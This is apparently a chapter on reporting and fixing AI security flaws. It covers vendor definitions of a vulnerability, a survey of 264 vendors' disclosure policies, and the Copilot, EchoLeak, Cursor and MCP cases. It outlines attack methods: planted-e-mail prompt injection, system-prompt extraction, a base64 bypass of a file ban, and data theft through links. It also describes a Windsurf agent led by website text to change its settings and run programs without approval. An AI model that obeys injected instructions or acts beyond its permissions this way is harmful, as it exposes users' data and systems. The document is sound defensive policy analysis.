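The bank, the application builder and the model developer must each decide whether the report of the planted e-mail describes a vulnerability before they can set its priority. A company that decides it does not will usually close the case. Unless that company names a better recipient, nobody is then responsible for the report, however serious the finding is. Companies apply different tests, so one may treat a finding as a vulnerability when another does not.

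### The competing tests

Under the oldest test, a behaviour is a vulnerability if it lets an attacker harm confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether a system works when people need it). The CVE program uses this test, and NVIDIA bases its case against CVE records for models on it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe the reasoning behind the test in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. A command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through SQL or a language model, because the mechanism matters less than the result.

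"Integrity" is hard to apply to a model. A successful jailbreak makes the model give an answer its developer tried to prevent, which seems like a loss of integrity. But the jailbreak doesn't change the weights or expose or alter anyone else's data, so a sceptic could argue that nothing has been compromised.

Microsoft applies a narrower test and asks whether the attacker crossed a security boundary. A security boundary is a separation that the vendor promises to enforce, such as the one between two users' data. The test is fairly easy to apply, but the vendor chooses which separations to promise.

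The broadest test is whether the system behaves differently from how its developer said it would. This can cover bias and false statements as well as stolen data. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure uses a version of this test, and FLARE-AI accepts a broad range of reports on a similar basis.

Google has a separate category, abuse risk, for some of the cases in between. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself and needs protections against exploitation at scale.

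Here is one reasonable reading of how the tests apply to five findings:

| Finding | Confidentiality, integrity or availability | Security boundary | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted e-mail makes the bank's assistant forward private messages | Violated | Crossed | Breached, if the builder says only employees can send mail |
| A user gets weapon instructions from a chatbot | Disputed | Not crossed | Breached, if the developer forbids such answers |
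| A user makes a chatbot print its system prompt | Violated only if the prompt holds secrets | Usually not crossed | Depends on what the developer promised |
| A chatbot invents a refund rule | Disputed | Not crossed | Breached, if errors exceed the stated rate |
| A model rates equally qualified applicants differently by ethnic group | Probably not violated | Not crossed | Breached, if the developer claims the model is unbiased |

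All three tests catch the planted e-mail. The arguments are mostly about the other rows, where the harm comes from what the model writes.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied which of these findings companies accept in practice. They started with the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories and narrowed the companies behind them to 264. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms (which pay outsiders for reporting flaws) and through search engines. They found 168 policy documents, some no longer than a contact address.

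Piao and colleagues' study, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, includes policy changes up to August 2025. Documents from 48 vendors explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 units and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.816.

They found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors. 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered only a contact. AI issues were mentioned by 18% of all vendors, but by 48% of model providers. A finder is therefore more likely to get clear instructions from the company that trained the model behind the bank's assistant than from the company that built the assistant.

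The next table counts how often policies that mention a type of finding accept it:

| Type of finding | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false output) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

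These shares are based on the study's counts. Its text also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination. The numbers are small, and they leave out every vendor that does not mention the type in question. Only three of the 264 vendors (about 1%) expressly accept jailbreaks.

Vendors most readily accept findings that they can describe by what the attacker gains, such as another customer's data. They are more doubtful about findings named after a technique or a kind of content. This may be partly due to wording, since a jailbreak that ends in stolen records could qualify as unauthorised access. A researcher reporting the planted e-mail would do well to describe the stolen messages first, then the prompt injection.

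The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | 9 encourage AI reports and give guidance; 29 add AI issues to an ordinary policy; 8 send them to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | 66 have their own policy that does not mention AI; 49 use a bounty platform whose form offers AI categories |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 have no reporting channel; 7 refuse AI reports |

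"Restrictive" makes the last group sound more hostile than it is, because 93% of its members have no channel for reports of any kind. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may also still fix an AI vulnerability. The company behind the code editor Cursor had such a policy, yet it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through Cursor's agent.

Reward levels give some support to the view that AI findings fit ordinary security programmes. Piao and colleagues found public reward information for AI vulnerabilities in 33 programmes. Twenty paid for them on the same scale as other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for them than for most comparable vulnerabilities, and four paid less.

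Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The true gap may be smaller, because the database relies heavily on the news media, which notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a quiet data theft. The researchers recommend that vendors track trends in these problems and give people a way to report them, but do not ask vendors to call them vulnerabilities.

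### The dispute over Microsoft Copilot

In January 2026, the boundary test became the subject of a public argument about Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, said he had found four vulnerabilities in it, and Microsoft disagreed. The news site BleepingComputer reported the dispute on 6 January, according to Mynavi News. TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection* groups Russell's findings under three headings:

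- Direct and indirect prompt injection could make Copilot reveal its system prompt.
- A user could get round Copilot's ban on certain file types. Russell encoded a banned file in base64, which represents any file as ordinary text, then uploaded the text and rebuilt the file inside the session.
- A user could run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

Microsoft closed the cases on the grounds that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the HackingPassion blog post *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Data Theft One Click*. In a statement that Mynavi News quotes, Microsoft said it had assessed the reports against its published criteria. It said a report may be out of scope if nobody crossed a security boundary, the effect stayed within the finder's own environment, or the information exposed was of low privilege. The statement did not match these reasons to Russell's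 individual findings.

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. He concluded that Microsoft was checking inputs poorly and could not blame a limitation common to all language models. Other specialists thought the behaviour did come from a limitation that all language models share.

Russell's comparison is useful evidence that Microsoft could prevent at least some of the behaviour. But Microsoft argued that the behaviour hurt nobody except, at most, the person causing it, and the comparison does not show otherwise. Behaviour that a company could prevent may still not count as a vulnerability under its rules.

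The system prompt is probably Russell's weakest case. TecnetOne reports OWASP's view that exposing a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability, but is dangerous when the prompt contains sensitive data or an application relies on it to enforce security. If the bank's builder had put a password in the prompt, the leak would be serious, and the builder could fix it by moving the password elsewhere.

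The file upload is a better case for Russell. Copilot had a rule against certain files and he got one past it, which is a flaw under a stated-policy test. Whether he also crossed a security boundary depends on the rule's purpose. If it protected Microsoft's servers or other customers from dangerous files, bypassing it matters a good deal. If the rebuilt file could do nothing outside his own isolated session, Microsoft's refusal is reasonable. The published accounts describe no harm to another user.

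Microsoft does accept prompt injections as vulnerabilities when they reach somebody else's data. In an attack called Reprompt, clicking one link could expose a victim's personal data that Copilot could read. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* reports that Microsoft confirmed it had patched the flaw. A later attack, SearchLeak, combined three weaknesses in the business version of Copilot: text in a web address became a prompt, an image loaded before a filter had cleaned the answer, and a Bing service helped the attacker get past limits on where the page could connect. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft fixed SearchLeak under a CVE identifier and rated it critical, its highest severity level.

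This creates a problem for finders who report a weakness before demonstrating its full impact. The first weakness in SearchLeak would have looked harmless if reported alone, because a user who puts instructions in a web address and opens it affects only their own session. In an earlier case, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a Copilot flaw in January 2024 that Microsoft first rated as low severity. After he showed that it could be used to steal data such as login codes, Microsoft reconsidered and patched it by July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*.

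A boundary test saves the vendor from investigating every odd answer, but it leaves the finder to build an attack proving that the behaviour can cross a security boundary. Some finders will lack the time or skill, and some will not want to create a working tool for data theft.

### Where rejected reports go

Vendors publish their working definitions of a vulnerability mainly in their bounty programme rules. These rules set out what a company pays for, and it may also fix problems it does not pay for. Microsoft, for example, does not usually pay for types of vulnerability for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. It also excludes prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and cases where a model only appears to run code.

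OpenAI has widened its bounty rules. *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, listed only one-off early access for safety testers at OpenAI, with no payments announced. OpenAI said at the time, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, that model security issues suit bounty programmes poorly because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

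OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* now pays for reports of some safety problems. It excludes jailbreaks, along with general ways around the content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if it gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is a milder form of the old objection, since a serious flaw that only retraining could reduce might fail it.

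According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google's abuse programme accepted prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft but excluded jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues report that Google told researchers a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Google's earlier criteria, as given in Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, also excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer anyone could find online.

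Anthropic takes the broadest view of the three. Piao and colleagues quote its invitation to report any model safety concern in Claude. The company pays for reports of certain weapons-related jailbreaks and runs the separate unpaid programme for Fable 5 described earlier.

For somebody with an ordinary jailbreak that does not concern weapons or hacking, the routes are as follows:

| Company | Public bounty programme | Other route |
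|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excluded | Separate reports of model behaviour; occasional private campaigns for particular harms, such as biological risks |
| Anthropic | Generally no reward | A report to Anthropic as a model safety concern |
| Google | Excluded | No disclosure programme for jailbreaks |
| Microsoft | Excluded if Microsoft classes it as a content issue | OpenAI, if the flaw is in an OpenAI model |

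Some reports that fall outside one programme clearly belong in another. OpenAI sends findings about access beyond a user's permissions to its security bounty, so a researcher who chose the wrong OpenAI programme loses little. The process is weaker when a report has to pass between companies. Suppose a Copilot user finds a jailbreak in the underlying OpenAI model. Microsoft, under its rules, would send the user to OpenAI, whose public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. The user can still file a content report, but OpenAI's system for those has no process for coordinating with other organisations, so other companies using the same model may never hear about the jailbreak.

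When a vendor refuses a finding, publication is sometimes the researcher's only remaining option. Google says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it buys "bugs, not silence" and does not try to control which issues researchers disclose, though it withholds rewards from those who give it no time to fix a problem first. Publishing warns other builders, but if the vendor was wrong about the danger, it also shows attackers a weakness they can exploit.

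### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024 to replace the universal definition of a vulnerability with one that depends on the product. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope that the vendor has documented. "Intent" states what the system is for, if possible with measurable targets. "Scope" sets the system's limits and lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not resolve within the next year.

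For example, a company might state that its malware detector misses 10% of malicious files. One missed file would then not be a flaw, but good evidence that the detector misses 30% would show one. If a text-to-image company promises pictures free of demographic bias, a report of bias could be valid even though no attacker is involved and no data has leaked.

The process has four steps:

1. The finder submits inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the vendor's documentation.
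2. The vendor checks that the examples support the report.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel.

The panel is the biggest departure from current practice. A vendor might object that the finder picked 20 unusual failures from among a million good answers, and cite private data as proof. The panel could examine that data without showing it to the finder, and could recognise the flaw if the data did not support the vendor's objection. The vendor would then keep the examples and retest them after each update, since a flaw can return in a later version.

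A test based on documentation can also help show who should act. Suppose the bank's builder says its assistant sends mail only when an employee asks, while the model developer says its model may obey instructions in documents. The planted e-mail then reveals a flaw in the assistant but not in the model.

As with NVIDIA's first question, vendors can avoid a finding by promising less. Cattell and colleagues give an example scope statement for a model with no protections that puts prompt injections out of scope. That may be honest for a raw model meant for other companies to build on. But if the developer and the builder both disclaim prompt injection, the bank has no flaw to report to either of them under this process.

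Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for some task, that task becomes part of the model's scope, even if the developer never advertised it. If 400 builders connected a model to e-mail, its developer could no longer treat e-mail as out of scope. The proposal does not set a threshold, and a developer would have to know what its customers build to apply the clause.

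Parts of the idea have spread beyond AI Village's trial. FLARE-AI also takes reports of flaws that are not conventional vulnerabilities, and several vendors now explain which AI findings they accept and why. But no major developer appears to have let an outside panel overrule its decision to reject a report, and the proposed public catalogue of flaws has not become an equivalent of the CVE list.

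### How to read a refusal

A refusal can mean that no boundary was crossed, that another party should act, or that nobody has accepted the work. Vendors' reasons help to tell these apart. Piao and colleagues counted the reasons that vendors give for excluding AI findings:

| Reason | Vendors | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated impact | 8 | Whether a fuller attack would reach another person |
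| Expected model behaviour | 7 | Whether the application should limit that behaviour |
| Not reproducible | 5 | How often the attack works |
| Low risk | 4 | Whether the risk grows when a builder adds tools |
| No patch possible | 2 | Whether somebody can limit the damage |

Only the first reason directly addresses whether the finder has shown a security violation, and even then it covers only what was demonstrated, not everything an attacker might do with the flaw. Microsoft gave Russell this kind of answer. It is fair evidence that his reports, as submitted, showed no harm to other users, but poor evidence of what would happen if a company connected Copilot to more of its systems.

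Vendors sometimes reject a finding because they think a different control should deal with the problem. The security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor replied that this was not a security issue because a feature called Workspace Trust should mitigate it. Workspace Trust asks programmers whether they trust a folder before the editor enables some of its features. The vendor's position therefore partly relies on programmers to judge whether a folder is safe, and they may not know that a file name can contain instructions for an AI assistant.

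Tenable also had trouble finding anyone to receive the report. It first wrote to GitHub on 9 July 2025, but GitHub accepted reports only through a platform that Tenable could not use. On 6 August, Tenable noticed that the project had become open source and that its reporting instructions now directed finders to Microsoft, so Tenable submitted the finding there.

Whether a flaw can be patched does not show how dangerous it is. A model developer may be right that it cannot eliminate prompt injections, but the application builder and the deployer may still be able to contain them. If the developer closes the report without telling the builder and deployer, it is acting as if they cannot do anything about the flaw either.

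Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to their model provider or disclose which AI services they use and direct finders to the right policy. It would also help if model developers guided finders who need to approach an application builder. If the bank's model developer rejects the report of the planted e-mail, it could explain which test the report failed, what further evidence would change the decision, and whether the builder should restrict the forwarding tool. The researcher could then send the builder the evidence and a specific request, instead of a finding that another company has rejected.

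## Which party can remove or contain a flaw

A company may agree that a finding is a vulnerability but be unable to act on it. The bank cannot retrain the model behind its mail assistant, and the model developer cannot disconnect the bank's mailbox. A researcher who wants the leak stopped needs to know what each organisation can change and how long that would take.

Some changes contain a flaw by limiting the damage while the cause remains, such as switching off the forwarding tool. Other changes remove the cause, so that the planted e-mail would fail even with the tool on. A patch for ordinary software often comes soon enough that containment hardly matters, but with an AI product, the two kinds of change may come from different companies, months apart.

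### The 2022 argument about patches

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned security teams not to expect patches that fully fix vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems. Programmers can often correct a mistake in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but training data shapes a model's behaviour, so there is rarely a faulty line to change. The available remedies tend to be partial, expensive or bad for performance.

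The most detailed example was image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by adding faint noise to a picture. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness used extra training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the same kinds of alteration still worked more than half the time. A defence can also create a new weakness. For example, protecting against images altered to hide a tank may make it easier to alter images so that a tank seems to appear.

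A developer that can fix a flaw may decide that the fix costs too much. According to Lohn and Hoffman, OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided that it was not critical enough to justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users and their security teams. They compared these users to Britain's National Health Service, which was still running Windows XP systems during the 2017 WannaCry attack. They wanted finders to inform users as well as vendors, to describe mitigations even when no patch existed, and to provide working exploits so users could test their own systems.

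The argument about patches still looks right for model behaviour, and OpenAI made much the same point about its own models in 2025. The argument is weaker for AI products as a whole, because many of their flaws are in the ordinary code around the model, where a builder can often fix them completely.

Lohn and Hoffman's view of exploits has held up less well, because the published text of a prompt injection, such as the planted e-mail, is itself a working exploit. They thought publishing exploits was less risky for machine learning than for traditional software because they considered attacks on machine learning brittle. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher might fail if a single frame showed the launcher in the wrong light.

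They also expected flaws to differ from user to user, because systems such as face recognition on phones adapt to their owners. With language models, hundreds of builders can rent access to the same model and inherit the same weakness. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, wrote that similar data thefts had appeared in a dozen products. But tools and settings still vary between customers, so a bank may not be able to tell from a version number alone whether it is exposed.

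Lohn and Hoffman divided the work between vendors and users. The application builder is now both, because it uses the developer's model and sells a product to the bank. Work the model developer cannot do may therefore fall to the builder and never reach the bank.

### What each party can change

The options differ between indirect prompt injections, where the user is usually the victim, and jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

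| Party | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Retrain the model; screen inputs and outputs with a classifier | The same; close the user's account | Refusals of harmless requests; training time |
| Application builder | Remove or restrict tools; keep untrusted text away from them | Limit the product to certain topics; filter answers | Lost features |
| Deployer | Disconnect data; require approval; watch the logs | Suspend the user; watch the logs | Staff time; less automation |

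A classifier is a separate model that checks for signs of an attack or a forbidden answer. A developer can usually update it faster than it can retrain the main model. Both measures reach every product that uses the hosted service, but they only make an attack less likely to succeed, not impossible.

Suppose that the planted e-mail works 2% of the time, as in the earlier example, and that retraining lowers this rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000 e-mails, the results would be as follows:

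| Success rate | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

Cutting the success rate by 95% would protect most of the mailboxes, but the attacker would still probably get into at least one. These invented figures also assume the attacker never rewords the e-mail. A test that only replays old attacks has the same limitation, so it can make a defence look stronger than it is. A builder comparing two versions of a model should ask for success rates before and after the change, the share of harmless requests each version refuses, and results from testers who knew about the defence and tried to beat it.

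The application builder can sometimes make a particular kind of damage impossible. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together allow data theft: the system can read private data, is exposed to malicious text, and can send data out. The builder of a mail assistant cannot easily remove the first two, because the product exists to handle private data and strangers' e-mails. The builder can stop the assistant from sending data out, but this requires dealing with links as well as removing the forwarding tool. In the attacks Willison describes, the model puts the stolen data into the address of a link, and the data reaches the attacker's server when somebody clicks it.

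The builder could also separate untrusted text from the tools. One copy of the model would read each e-mail without access to any tools and return only a label from a fixed list, such as "complaint" or "invoice". A second copy, with access to the tools, would receive only the label. An attacker could still plant an instruction that causes a wrong label, but could not use it to dictate a message. The drawback is that the second copy could not answer a question in the e-mail, because it would not see the question.

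These measures are much less effective against jailbreaks, because a chatbot with no tools can still write dangerous instructions. The developer's training and classifiers therefore matter most. A builder can help if its product has a narrow purpose, by restricting the topics it covers. A bank's assistant, for example, doesn't need to discuss chemistry.

The deployer can often act fastest, because disconnecting a mailbox needs no new software. But the deployer has to know about the flaw first, and in the cases below it was often the last to find out.

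### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Security, a company that researches attacks on AI systems, found a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, let an outsider use an e-mail to extract information from the Microsoft 365 services connected to a user's Copilot, without the user clicking on anything. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft, which took nearly five months to fix it, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*.

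Microsoft first tried to contain the flaw by blocking the attack's routes through the affected apps. TechSpot reports that this failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and the attack had so many possible routes. Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready by April, then delayed it after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, described the total time as on the "very high side of something like this".

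The flaw was already fixed when it became public in June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft assigned it CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and users needed to do nothing more. Microsoft is well placed to check its own service for attacks, but prompt injections can leave little evidence, so it could have missed one.

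EchoLeak does not fit the 2022 prediction that the work would move to users. Microsoft built the application and ran the service, so it could change the product for every customer at once. Customers did not need to choose a safe version. They could not have used the public record to do so, because the field for the affected version of Copilot in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* contains only a dash.

With a warning, customers could have reduced their exposure during those five months, for example by limiting the files that Copilot could read. Lohn and Hoffman's advice to inform users would have favoured a warning, but a detailed one might have taught attackers a method that Microsoft had already failed to block. Microsoft could have recommended tighter permissions without describing the attack, although a prominent warning would still have encouraged people to look for the flaw.

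Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at SOCRadar, said in SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) that the problem was not limited to Copilot. Citing Aim Security's researchers, he said it affected any assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (looking up documents to help write an answer) and handles untrusted text alongside internal data. Microsoft's repair protected Copilot's customers, but builders of similar assistants still had to test and change their own products, and they could not start until they knew about the attack.

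### A planted program in Cursor

The code editor Cursor had a much simpler flaw. When a developer opened a project on Windows, Cursor looked for git.exe, the program that tracks versions of code, in several places, including the project's own folder. If an attacker had put a malicious program with that name there, Cursor ran it without asking. Mindgard, the security company that found the flaw, stresses in *Cursor 0day* that the attack involves no prompt injection, jailbreak or manipulation of a model.

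| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and reports it to Cursor's published security address |
| Following months | Cursor's security chief blames an automation failure for the silence and invites Mindgard to its private bounty programme on HackerOne |
| Following months | The programme closes the new report as out of scope, then HackerOne reopens it, reproduces the flaw and passes the details to Cursor |
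| 14 July 2026 | Mindgard publishes its findings, saying that the latest version it tested still has the flaw |
| 17 July 2026 | The security company VulnCheck publishes a CVE record |
| August 2026 | Cursor announces that it has changed the code and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later |

The entries up to publication follow Mindgard's account. Cursor confirms in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that it judged the report out of scope, and admits that it did not reply to the researcher in good time. It says that customers decide which projects and tools to bring into their environment, while Cursor gives them controls for managing that risk. It adds that the attack works only on Windows, and only if someone opens a folder that already contains the malicious file.

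One of those controls is Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Mindgard, which found the flaw, replies in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that Workspace Trust is off by default, that the restricted mode disables Cursor's AI features, and that Cursor had not shown that this mode stops the attack. If Mindgard is right, customers who used this control had to give up most of what they were paying for, even though nobody had shown that it would protect them.

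Mindgard has the better argument about who should have removed the flaw. Customers could not have changed Cursor's code themselves. Developers often open unfamiliar projects to inspect them, and they cannot decide whether to trust a project if the editor never prompts them to. Several other Git tools had already fixed the same weakness by looking for Git only in trusted locations. Cursor's August fix similarly uses a validated full path and rejects any copy of Git in the project folder.

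By SSVC's standards, seven months was too long to leave the flaw unfixed, even though it was not an emergency. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) includes CISA's values for the flaw: a public proof of concept, not automatable, and total technical impact. If we assume that developers' computers are diffuse targets and that public safety impact is minimal, CERT/CC's supplier tree gives "scheduled" both before and after publication, which means Cursor should have included the fix in a regular release. Mindgard gives two figures for the number of versions Cursor shipped while the flaw remained, more than 70 and more than 197. Even the lower figure is about one version every three days.

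Customers could have contained the flaw in the meantime. Mindgard advises administrators to use Windows controls to stop any program with that name from running in the folders where developers keep their projects. Blocking one known malicious file would not be enough, because an attacker can easily produce a different one. People without managed computers can open unfamiliar projects in an isolated virtual machine. Customers can take these steps without Cursor's help, but they had no public warning that they needed to until July 2026.

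After Mindgard published the flaw, a customer wrote in the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)* that its security team had paused the use of Cursor because it could find no official statement about a fix. Press reports had quoted Cursor as saying that it addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before publication. The customer's own tests suggested that a recent version no longer ran the planted file, but nobody had named the version that contained the fix. The CVE record listed version 3.2.16 as affected but gave no safe version.

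Cursor later confirmed in the same thread that, in addition to offering Workspace Trust, it had changed how the editor finds Git, and it promised to communicate such fixes better. If the 13 July date is correct, some customers were avoiding the editor after Cursor had already fixed it.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. An application can use it to start a connector program, called an MCP server, on the same computer and exchange text with it through standard input and output (stdio). Many builders use the project's software development kits (SDKs), libraries of ready-made code. The builder gives the SDK a command, and the SDK runs it to start the server.

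According to *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX, the SDKs run any command they receive, even if it does not start an MCP server. This is harmless if the builder wrote the command. If the application lets an outsider supply it, for example through an unprotected settings page, the outsider can take over the computer. OX says it ran commands on six live commercial platforms this way. It estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, though it counted only about 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

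OX Security asked Anthropic to change the SDKs and described two proposals in its technical account. Developers could list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Or the SDKs could require developers to switch on a clearly labelled unsafe mode before running arbitrary commands. OX Security argues that one upstream change would protect many products. It also sells tools that detect this problem, so it benefits from the attention.

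Anthropic declined to change the behaviour that OX Security reported in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to OX Security's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, Anthropic called the behaviour expected and considered developers responsible for checking the input. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, dates the first contact between the two companies to 7 January 2026 and quotes Anthropic as calling the design "a secure default".

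The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy supports part of this account. It warns that stdio does not isolate the programs it starts. Organisations that run these programs with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. But the policy mainly discusses a malicious server or client attacking the other, so it does not directly settle OX Security's case, in which a builder lets a stranger choose the command.

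Anthropic's position has a reasonable technical basis. The feature is meant to start programs, and the SDK cannot determine whether a command came from the builder's own settings or from a web form filled in by a stranger. The builder designed the form, so it can make that distinction. Still, a label such as "unsafe mode" would be only a minor inconvenience to honest developers and might alert those who had not noticed the danger.

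Commands are hard to filter, as OX Security's experience with Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, shows. Flowise had noticed the risk and allowed only certain programs to run, but OX Security got past this filter in one step by hiding a forbidden command in the options of a permitted program. OX Security concludes that builders' own filters are not enough. But an upstream list of permitted programs would have the same weakness unless it also limited which options they could use.

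Without a change upstream, OX Security had to approach each project separately and made more than 30 disclosures. In its list of ten affected products with CVE identifiers, three had a patch, one had an added warning, and six were marked only as reported. The developers of LangFlow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, received a report on 11 January 2026 and did not directly acknowledge it until 18 March, 66 days later.

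OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names 13 projects whose maintainers treated the behaviour as expected. They include LangChain's MCP adapters, Amazon's tools for running MCP servers, and NVIDIA's agent toolkit. OX Security sorts their reasons into three kinds: the product exists to let users run code, the developers who use the component must secure their own applications, or the code runs in a sandbox that protects other users' data. OX Security accepts the sandbox argument but replies that attackers could still steal computing power.

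These refusals were better founded where users deliberately run code on their own isolated machines, since those users do not need protection from themselves. The flaw in the code editor Windsurf was more serious, because text on a malicious website could make its AI agent change the MCP settings and start a program without the user's approval. The other editors that OX Security tested asked for at least one approval, though users might not understand what they were approving. Windsurf's maker could prevent this attack by stopping the agent from editing those settings, whatever Anthropic does with the SDKs.

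Later changes to MCP show that upstream repairs can create work for builders. The specification's 28 July 2026 version removed several older risks and required stronger authentication. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the cloud company Akamai, reports that the new version also gave developers and operators more to secure. For example, client programs now hold session state, which an attacker might alter to reach someone else's data.

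In October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories and patched versions for its TypeScript SDK. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) warns that three of the five patches do not work unless builders also change their own code or settings. One of the three flaws can let one client's answers reach another client. The SDK's maintainers had to write the new version, and each builder then had to install it and adapt its server. A builder that only updated the library might wrongly believe its server was safe.

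### Who can act first, and what they need to know

The party that could contain each flaw was often different from the one that could remove it:

| Case | Could contain the damage | Could remove the cause | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft, and customers who limited Copilot's access | Microsoft | Customers had no warning for nearly five months |
| Cursor | Administrators who blocked the planted program | Cursor | Customers had no warning for seven months, then no official fixed version |
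| MCP commands | Whoever ran an affected product, by isolating it or taking it off the internet | Each builder; the SDK maintainers could have made the mistake less likely | Some builders did not know that their settings pages exposed the command |
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Whoever ran an affected server, by taking it offline | SDK maintainers and builders together | Builders had to learn that updating was not enough |

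A finder should therefore report the flaw to both kinds of party where possible. If the researcher told only the bank about the planted e-mail, the bank could disconnect the mailbox, but the builder's other customers would remain exposed.

Finders often cannot reach deployers privately. Mindgard had no list of the companies that used Cursor, so it could warn them only by publishing, which also informed attackers. Cursor could have warned its customers directly. A builder that neither fixes a flaw nor tells its customers about it prevents both removal and containment, even though customers may need only a message from the builder to contain the flaw.

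The parties also need different information. The bank needs to know which feature to switch off and how to check whether the attack has happened. The builder needs the planted e-mail and the bank's settings, because its test copy of the assistant may have different permissions. The model developer needs the model's version, the attack's success rate and the full text that the builder's application sent to the model. If the researcher has only the e-mail, the developer cannot reproduce the failure until the builder supplies the rest of the text.

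After retraining the model, the developer should also tell the builder which version contains the change and how often the attack still works. The builder can then test the assistant with its tools connected and tell the bank whether it is safe to restore the forwarding feature. If the attack still succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the bank might allow forwarding to colleagues but permanently keep the restriction on outside addresses.
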